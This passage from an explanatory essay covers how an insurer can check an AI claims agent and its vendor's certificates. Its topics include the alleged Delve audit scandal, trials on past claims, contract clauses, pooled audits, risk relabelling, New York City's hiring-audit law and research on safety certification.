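| Check | What it would have shown, if the allegations are true | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the audit firm | Whether it had a licence and a peer review result | A licensed firm that signed without testing |
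| Read one report closely | A reason that didn't fit the control; an untested response to incidents | Identical text in other reports |
| Ask for the penetration test | That the company had never had one | Gaps outside the test |
| Check five controls at random | Almost certainly, a missing control | One or two isolated gaps |
| Compare several reports | The same conclusions with the same mistakes | How secure each company really was |

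Price was another clue, although Delve's customers could see it more easily than the companies they sold to. According to DeepDelver, Delve first quoted $15,000 for a SOC 2 report, then dropped to $6,000 during negotiations and included an ISO 27001 certificate and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if both audits had cost nothing, that would have left $30 an hour for the tester. This is a good reason to ask a vendor how many hours its assessor worked.

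The Delve dispute is about security controls, and nobody has made similar allegations about the tests behind AIUC-1 or the outside evaluations of frontier models. But an insurer buying an AI agent will usually receive a SOC 2 report, and very few buyers will have leaked information to help them assess it.

### Trials on the insurer's own claims

The buyer can also produce its own evidence. Before signing, the insurer could take 1,000 claims that its staff closed last year and run them through the agent. If the agent reached the same decision as the original handler on 940, a senior handler would need to review only the other 60, without knowing which decision was the agent's. At 20 minutes a claim, this would take 20 hours. The senior handler might find that the agent was wrong on 25 claims, the original handler was wrong on 30, and the policy was ambiguous on the other five.

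The agent was therefore wrong on at least 2.5% of the claims. Its error rate could be higher, because the agent and the handler may have made the same mistake on some of the 940. The senior handler could check 100 of those at random, which would take another 33 hours. If all 100 were right, the rule of three would still allow an error rate of up to about 3%, or 28 of the 940. The agent's error rate on these claims would then be between 2.5% and about 5.3%, and the handlers' between 3% and 5.8%, but none of the certificates in the file includes either rate.

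A trial can test for other risks that the certificates leave out. To see whether the agent treats some neighbourhoods worse, staff can submit 200 claims twice, changing only the address. Any claim with two different outcomes needs an explanation. This test would miss unfairness that comes from photographs of people's homes or the way they write. Comparing refusal rates between real neighbourhoods might catch that, but the insurer would need roughly 700 claims from each of two areas to have a good chance of distinguishing a 10% refusal rate from a 15% one.

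Staff can test the handlers too. Airport security software sometimes inserts a false image of a weapon into a bag's X-ray to see whether the screener notices. The insurer could similarly add a few deliberately wrong recommendations to each handler's weekly work and cancel them before any money moves. A handler who approves most of them has stopped reading the files. It would be fair to warn handlers beforehand that some cases are planted.

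Trials also have weaknesses. The vendor may supply a version that differs from the one it later installs, so staff should record the version and repeat part of the trial after installation. The vendor can tune the agent to any trial claims it keeps, so the insurer should hold some back. A trial on last year's claims may not show how the agent handles new kinds of fraud. A trial also reveals almost nothing about whether the vendor protects policyholders' data, so the SOC 2 report is still useful.

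### What to put in the contract

Most of the questions that need the vendor's help are easier to ask before the insurer signs, when the vendor still wants something. DORA gives EU insurers rights to inspect and audit many of their technology suppliers, but a right to inspect is of limited use to somebody who doesn't know that anything has changed. The contract could also give the insurer:

- the full report of each assessment, under a confidentiality agreement;
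- thirty days' notice before the vendor changes the model, the agent's tools or its sources of data;
- notice within three days of any incident, at any customer, that could also affect the insurer;
- immediate notice if an assessor qualifies, suspends or withdraws a certificate, or resigns;
- permission for the assessor to confirm its report and answer written questions about scope;
- a right to repeat the trial after a change, and to leave without penalty if the agent does worse.

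The clause on incidents should extend to the vendor's own suppliers. Mercor, a startup that provides training data to AI companies, confirmed a major data breach in April 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the attackers got in through LiteLLM, third-party software that connects applications to AI models. Customers whose clause covered only attacks on the vendor's own systems could have spent days arguing over whether it applied.

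A company can give its customers good notice quickly. Scape published *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) the day after it learned of the allegations. It told customers that it had used Delve and that its security controls existed independently of Delve. The notice didn't prove that the controls worked, but customers could ask for evidence immediately instead of waiting for the next annual review.

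A large vendor may refuse some of these terms, particularly notice of incidents at other customers, though it might agree to describe those incidents without naming the customers. If it refuses to give any notice of model changes, the board should assume that every certificate describes an earlier product, and should pay for its own regular testing or choose another vendor.

### Second opinions and internal audit

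The insurer could get a second opinion without a second audit by paying an experienced SOC 2 auditor for half a day to read the vendor's report and point out anything that looks copied, untested or irrelevant. Someone who has read hundreds of these reports can compare it with others, which a buyer with only one report can't do. The insurer could also request the formal engagement letter from the vendor's original auditor, which normally sets out what the client hired the auditor to do. Delve has offered its customers such a letter.

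If the insurer commissions new tests, it should choose them with Goldman's point about agreement in mind. If the first assessor ran thousands of automated attacks, a second assessor using the same library of attacks would add little. The insurer would probably learn more from having two people spend a week trying to get false invoices past the agent.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes a team that could make sure this information reaches the directors. In corporate governance, internal audit checks whether a company's risk management and controls work. It is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, typically through the audit committee. In the widely used Three Lines Model, the first line is the staff who run a product and manage its risks, the second is the risk and compliance specialists who support and challenge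 them, and the third is internal audit, which gives the board an assessment independent of both.

Schuett argues that internal auditors at companies that train frontier models could find risk practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and give whistleblowers someone to go to. Much of this also applies to companies that deploy the models. At the insurer, the manager who chose the claims agent may also report on it, and is unlikely to emphasise a bad trial. An internal auditor could rerun a sample of the trial, check that somebody reads the vendor's notices, and tell the audit committee directly if nobody does. An EU insurer should already have an internal audit team, because Solvency II requires one.

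Schuett acknowledges that internal audit has limits. It slows things down, senior managers can gain influence over it, and its quality depends on its staff. The last limit may be the hardest for an insurer, whose internal auditors are likely to know a lot about reserves and expenses and very little about language models. They don't need to evaluate the model to find that handlers approved 19 of 20 planted mistakes, but they would need to bring in help to test for prompt attacks.

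### Small deployers and pooled checking

A small company could fairly reply that it can't afford any of this. A twelve-person firm that buys an AI agent to answer customer emails has no internal auditor, and the vendor won't negotiate its standard contract for one small sale. If checking costs more than the agent saves, the firm will either skip the checks or do without the agent.

Some of the most useful checks take little time, though. Reading the scope and looking up the auditor takes an hour or two. Asking for the penetration test takes one email, and by DeepDelver's account that was enough to expose the problem. The firm can try the agent on 50 old emails in an afternoon. A clean result would still allow a failure rate of 6%, but it would rule out an agent that fails one time in five. A small deployer can't easily hire experts, compare reports or insist on better terms.

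Several deployers together can do all three, and European financial firms have some experience of this. The European Banking Authority's guidelines on outsourcing let banks join a supplier's other clients in a *pooled audit*. Banks and insurers also audit large cloud companies through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, which Deutsche Börse started in 2017. The supplier also benefits, because it can deal with one team of auditors instead of forty.

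Companies that use the same AI agent can save money and get stronger evidence by assessing it together. If forty insurers use the same claims agent and split the £120,000 cost of an outside assessment, each pays £3,000. If each insurer checks 100 of the agent's decisions and finds no errors, it can conclude from its own results only that the error rate is probably below about 3%. Pooling all 4,000 results lowers that limit to about 0.075%. This works only for tasks that are alike across the group, such as reading photographs of damaged cars. An insurer with unusual policy wording would still have to test how the agent interprets it.

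Pooling would also have made the Delve pattern easier to find. DeepDelver's investigation began when people at several customers compared experiences and decided to work together. A trade association that collected five reports from the same audit firm could make the comparison the AICPA now recommends to peer reviewers. The association would need the vendors' permission, because SOC 2 reports are confidential and restricted to specified kinds of reader. Honest vendors have some reason to agree, since a competitor's copied report makes their own less valuable.

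Groups of competitors have to be careful about competition law. Insurers can share the agent's error rates, but they should not share how much they intend to pay for a repair, such as fixing a dented door. Members may also be tempted to let the others pay. An association can deal with that by giving the results only to contributors, but this leaves out the smallest firms, which need the results most.

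A more serious drawback is that forty insurers would depend on one team's judgement. If that team overlooked a way of hiding instructions in photographs, all forty could lose money to it in the same week. The group could reduce this danger by changing its assessor every few years and asking a few members to keep running their own trials, with claims and methods the shared assessor hasn't seen.

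## The difference between reducing a risk and relabelling it

Suppose the insurer's checks go reasonably well and it buys the claims agent. Its chief risk officer then adds the agent's risks to the risk register, a company's list of what could go wrong, how serious it would be and what the company is doing about it. One entry is the risk that the agent will lead the insurer to refuse valid claims. The vendor's certificates are already on file, so the risk officer could write "independently certified" beside the entry and change its rating from high to low.

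A risk officer relabels a risk by recording it as lower, or as somebody else's, when neither its likelihood nor its harm has changed. This need not be dishonest, because the people who write the label often believe it.

### Four responses to a risk

Risk managers usually choose among four responses:

- *Avoid* the risk by not doing the thing that causes it. The insurer could stop the agent from recommending refusals.
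- *Reduce* it by making the harm rarer or smaller. The insurer could have an experienced handler look at those claims again.
- *Share* it by getting somebody else to bear part of the cost, usually through insurance or an indemnity.
- *Accept* it and carry on, knowing what it may cost.

A certificate gives the insurer information that can help it choose a response to a risk, but obtaining the certificate isn't a response. An agent that causes twenty wrongful refusals a year will cause just as many after somebody files the certificate. If the insurer marks the risk "low" and does nothing more, it has in practice accepted the risk without anyone looking at the figure and agreeing to it.

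### The insurer's register

Suppose the handlers have got used to agreeing with the agent's recommendations on large claims, and as a result the insurer wrongly refuses 20 such claims a year. If a wrongful refusal costs the policyholder $50,000 on average, the expected harm is $1 million a year.

| What the insurer does | Response | Wrongful refusals a year | Expected harm to policyholders |
|---|---|---|---|
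| Files the certificate and marks the risk "low" | None | 20 | $1 million |
| Gets an indemnity from the vendor, capped at $250,000 a year | Share | 20 | $1 million |
| Adds a human review that catches 60% of wrongful refusals | Reduce | 8 | $400,000 |
| Stops the agent from recommending refusals | Avoid | None from the agent | Depends on the handlers' own mistakes |

The indemnity shifts some of the cost to the vendor but does not reduce the original harm. If all 20 policyholders complained and had to be compensated in full, the insurer would pay $1 million and recover $250,000 from the vendor. Twenty households would still have spent months without a usable kitchen. If only five complained, the insurer would pay $250,000 and the vendor would reimburse all of it. The other 15 households would be $750,000 worse off in total, but a register that counted only the insurer's own losses would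 show a risk of zero.

The review reduces the harm, and it can be cheap. If the agent recommends 1,000 refusals a year and a second look takes an hour at $60, the review costs $60,000 and prevents $600,000 of harm. But the 60% catch rate is an estimate. If the insurer planted 20 wrongful refusals and the reviewers caught 12, their true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, which would leave between about $190,000 and $640,000 of harm. Reviewers can also stop paying attention. If they caught only 10% by the following year, the harm would rise to $900,000, and an unchanged register entry of $400,000 would have become a label.

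If the insurer avoids the risk by taking the agent out of these decisions, it brings back whatever mistakes its human handlers made before, since they refuse valid claims too. The insurer should compare the agent with those handlers, because no error-free alternative is available.

### When a lower figure is justified

A company can honestly lower a rating without changing anything if it had overestimated the risk. Suppose that the insurer has no results of its own yet. It knows that adequate agents cause about 8 wrongful refusals a year and inadequate ones about 48, and that 70% of the agents on the market are adequate. The expected number is then

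0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 48 = 20

With the invented pass rates from the earlier Bayes' rule example, a certificate raises the chance that the agent is adequate from 70% to about 88%. The expected number falls to about 13, and the expected harm falls from $1 million to about $640,000. The insurer has good reason to think that it bought one of the better agents, although the agent itself has not improved.

This works only if the assessor tested for the risk in question. None of the assessors in the insurer's file measured how often the agent recommends refusing valid claims, so their certificates give the risk officer almost no reason to lower this figure. Once the insurer has counted 20 wrongful refusals in its own records, even a relevant certificate would add very little information.

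### A test for relabelling

A certificate can reduce harm only if somebody acts differently because of it or the assessment behind it. The vendor might repair a fault, the insurer might add a control, or the board might make a different decision. One test is to name the repair, control or decision that would have been different without the certificate. If nobody can name one, the expected harm probably hasn't changed.

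The risk officer might hear any of these answers:

| Answer | What happened to the risk |
|---|---|
| "While preparing for the audit, the vendor found that the agent misread scanned policies, and fixed it." | Reduced, if a retest confirms the repair |
| "We chose this vendor over one whose agent did worse on the same test." | Reduced, if the test covered wrongful refusals |
| "The board felt more comfortable." | Relabelled |
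| "The agent is certified, so we stopped the second review." | Increased, from $400,000 to $1 million |

The last answer shows why it matters to ask whether the change raised or lowered the risk. If a company removes a working control because of a certificate, the certificate has done more damage than if nobody had read it.

The test has two weaknesses. People can easily invent a decision after the fact, so the risk officer should look for minutes or a repair log from the time. The test can also miss real improvements. A vendor's engineers may work a little more carefully all year because they know an auditor is coming, yet nobody could point to a particular repair. Detecting that kind of improvement would require comparing the mistakes of many vendors over several years.

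### Why sensible people relabel risks

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains why an organisation might keep a procedure that has little effect on its work. It argues that many formal structures exist because society expects them. It calls these expectations "myths" because people take them for granted as the proper way to run an organisation, whether or not anyone has shown that they work. A myth in this sense may be true. An organisation that adopts these myths gains legitimacy and resources, and is more likely to survive.

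The expected structure often fits the daily work badly, so organisations let the work depart from it, which sociologists call *decoupling*. Meyer and Rowan also argued that such organisations reduce internal control to keep their legitimacy, since close inspection might reveal the gap. The insurer could have an AI policy, an AI committee and a certified vendor while its handlers approve whatever gets them through the day's claims. The insurer would then have a reason not to count wrongful refusals. This can happen without anyone being cynical, since the committee may work hard on the policy and assume that the handlers follow it.

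The theory helps explain why useless certificates survive, but it is less help in identifying them. Certification that made a vendor's product safer would also bring the vendor legitimacy, so finding that certified vendors win more customers wouldn't show whether their products had become safer.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, applied similar ideas to auditors in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*. The book describes how auditors often check an organisation's system for controlling its work instead of the work itself, and how an audit can reassure people even when it is unclear what the auditor found. Such an audit is partly a ritual, because following the approved procedure matters more than the result.

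*The Risk Management of Everything* (Power, 2004), a later lecture to accountants, distinguished primary from secondary risk. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are seriously wrong. The secondary risk is that the auditor will lose money or reputation if they are. Power argued that professions, insurers and governments were increasingly directing their effort at secondary risk. In one of his examples, university teachers had made their references blander over the years, so employers learned little from them and hired consultants to check applicants instead. Power predicted that auditors' reports would also settle into standard, defensive wording. The identical conclusions in the leaked Delve reports would be an extreme case, if the allegations are true.

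Power doesn't blame individuals for protecting themselves, because self-protection is rational. A certificate does protect the insurer's risk officer. If a newspaper reports that the insurer refused to pay for a family's burnt kitchen, the risk officer can show that an outside body had certified the vendor. Regulators treat that as evidence of care, much as the reporting system protected Boeing's directors in the second lawsuit. So when the risk officer feels that the certificate has made things safer, that may be true for the risk officer personally.

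The insurer could deal with this by splitting the entry in its register into two lines, one for the expected harm to policyholders and one for the insurer's own exposure to fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. A certificate might reasonably lower the second figure while the first stayed at $1 million.

Power admits that the two kinds of risk can overlap for companies that depend on their reputation. An insurer known for refusing valid claims will lose customers, so protecting its name partly protects policyholders too. But this only works if policyholders find out that a refusal was wrong, and many people who receive a firmly worded letter quoting their policy will assume the refusal was right. Power's argument also rests more on observation than measurement. He called his review of twenty years of accountancy magazines "impressionistic". Studies of audit and certification schemes provide better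 evidence, and their results are mixed.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. Since July 2023, employers that use such software have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check it for bias by race and sex, publish a summary of the audit, and tell candidates about the software.

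The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the *impact ratio* for women is 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might be breaking others.

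For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The employer judges whether its own use of a tool meets any of these conditions. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

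An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer without a published audit has no such tool, has one that the law doesn't cover, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". It makes the scheme almost impossible to evaluate, because nobody knows how many audits there should be.

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results, because a low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. The highest fine for not publishing is $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 over a year, and a lawsuit can cost much more. Auditors told researchers that some of their clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is consistent with employers withholding bad results.

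By November 2024, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues had found 116 published audits, including some for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). Of those audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8, though one low ratio among many is enough to put an audit in that group. The researchers were more worried that 83% of the audits were missing some applicants' race or sex.

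Missing data can hide a problem. Suppose that a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives a comfortable ratio of 0.9. Another 20 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 20 were women whom the tool rejected, it selected 45 of 120 women, or 37.5%, and the ratio falls to 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of worst-case calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The missing applicants are unlikely to have all belonged to one group. When the researchers assumed instead that they were distributed like the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

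Some audits had little to do with the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer's audit might include data on very few of its own applicants. When there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator. Companies still drew broad conclusions. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

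The city did little to correct this. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. The state auditors also made test complaints to the city's helpline, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. In one call, staff told the caller to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

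Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. The department said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which isn't surprising if most complaints never reached it. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

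Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division that can handle complex data. WilmerHale expects the department to look closely at algorithmic decisions.

The law probably had some real effects. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York City. This was more than relabelling because the employer made a different decision, although the recruiters who took over may be more or less biased than the software. Wright and colleagues also think the law made some employers measure their results and discuss whether they needed the tools at all. But an employer that posted a pooled audit and changed nothing else had only relabelled the risk.

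### Certified workplaces and accidents

The best comparison for the vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may be OHSAS 18001, an older standard that required a company to have a system for managing health and safety at work. ISO 45001 has since replaced it. Governments and insurers count workplace accidents, so researchers can check whether certified companies have fewer of them.

A lower accident rate among certified companies could mean that safer companies apply, that certification makes companies safer, or both. To tell which, researchers need each company's accident record before certification, and they need to know how the records of similar uncertified companies changed over the same period.

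In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined US certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury data. Workplaces that chose certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. They also improved more after certification than similar uncertified workplaces did, and the researchers estimate that certification cut their injuries and illnesses by 20%.

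*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 certified Danish workplaces with 12,297 similar ones. Two years before certification, the risk of a severe accident was already 14% lower at the workplaces that later got a certificate. Three years after certification, it was 15% lower, which is practically the same. The total number of reportable accidents hadn't fallen either.

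The researchers offer two explanations for the early difference. Safer workplaces may have been more likely to apply, or workplaces may have become safer while preparing for certification. Preparation could explain all of the difference only if managers made their improvements more than two years before receiving the certificate. Some may have done so, but the first explanation seems at least as likely.

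An earlier Danish survey helps explain how certification might work and where it can fail. Madsen, Thorsen and colleagues (2022), in *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters*, set out the theory in four steps, which apply equally well to the claims agent's vendor:

1. The audit reveals a weak process. The vendor has no record of wrongful refusals.
2. The company improves the process. It starts a log and puts somebody in charge of it.
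3. The better process leads to a practical change. An engineer finds out why the agent misreads scanned policies and fixes it.
4. Harm falls. Fewer policyholders receive a wrongful refusal.

A management-system certificate is mainly evidence about the second step. In the survey of 4,202 Danish workplaces, certified ones reported doing more than others on both processes and practical prevention, so Madsen and colleagues concluded that most weren't using the certificate just for show. However, a small group had strong processes and weak prevention, which sociologists call decoupling. An auditor who mainly checked processes could easily miss it. The workplaces also rated themselves, and managers who had just paid for a certificate may have overrated their own safety work.

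Danish companies had another reason to want the certificate. The labour inspectorate didn't visit certified workplaces, and it put a smiley face next to their names on its website. An unsafe company that passed the audit would also have escaped a government inspection. Regulators might create a similar incentive if they supervise certified AI companies less closely.

The American result is encouraging for certification, but the Danish one suggests that it may not hold everywhere. If better companies tend to hold a certificate, an insurer choosing between two vendors could use it to pick the one that is probably safer, even if companies don't improve after being certified. The certificate wouldn't help an insurer that had already bought the agent, and it wouldn't reduce the total number of wrongful refusals if another insurer bought the worse agent instead.

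Accident research also indicates which changes are worth asking for. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a review of 100 studies, found that engineering controls, such as a guard on a machine, reduced injuries more than other approaches. For the claims agent, the nearest equivalent would be software that can't send a refusal letter until a second handler has entered a decision. That is likely to work better than a policy reminding handlers to be careful, although either could satisfy an auditor looking for evidence of human oversight.

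### Whether preparing for an assessment improves AI

The best defence of certificates is that suppliers fix things while preparing for them. A vendor that has to show an auditor its log of wrongful refusals must first create one, and may discover problems it didn't know about. Certification could therefore make a product safer even if the certificate is a poor guide for buyers. Factories in Gujarat polluted less after their auditors became more honest, so outside checks can change behaviour, at least where a regulator punishes bad results.

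A list of repairs is some evidence that certification reduced a risk, but a board also needs evidence that mistakes that harm people became rarer. TRUSTe, which sold website privacy seals, said that every site it certified had to make changes first, yet those sites were less trustworthy than others.

Suppose that vendors who never seek a certificate make 20 mistakes per 1,000 claims throughout. Certified vendors' results would then follow a different pattern depending on how certification works:

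| Explanation | Mistakes two years before certification | On the day | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better vendors apply | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Preparing makes vendors fix things | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| Repeat audits make vendors improve | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| The certificate is only a label | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A buyer who looked only at the last column couldn't tell the top three explanations apart. The Danish accident figures seem to fit the first explanation, but they would also fit the second if companies had started preparing early enough.

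A randomised trial would give a clearer answer. An industry association could recruit 60 vendors that all want a certificate, choose half at random to start preparing now, and ask the rest to wait a year. After the year, it would test every vendor's agent on the same set of unseen claims. Since all the vendors wanted the certificate, a difference between the groups couldn't be due to better vendors applying.

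A vendor that keeps its old versions can also run its agent from before the audit preparation and its current agent on the same claims. Factories don't allow this comparison, because nobody can rerun last year's accidents with this year's safety measures. If the developer has released a better model in the meantime, the vendor should also run its new software on the old model. Otherwise it may credit the audit with an improvement that came from the developer's new model.

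The insurer could ask its vendor for this comparison before renewing the contract. It would need to supply a few thousand old claims with known answers, because six fewer mistakes in a thousand could be luck. If the vendor hasn't kept the old version, or the developer has withdrawn the old model, the insurer can ask for a dated list of the faults the vendor fixed while preparing, and check whether the current agent still has any of them.
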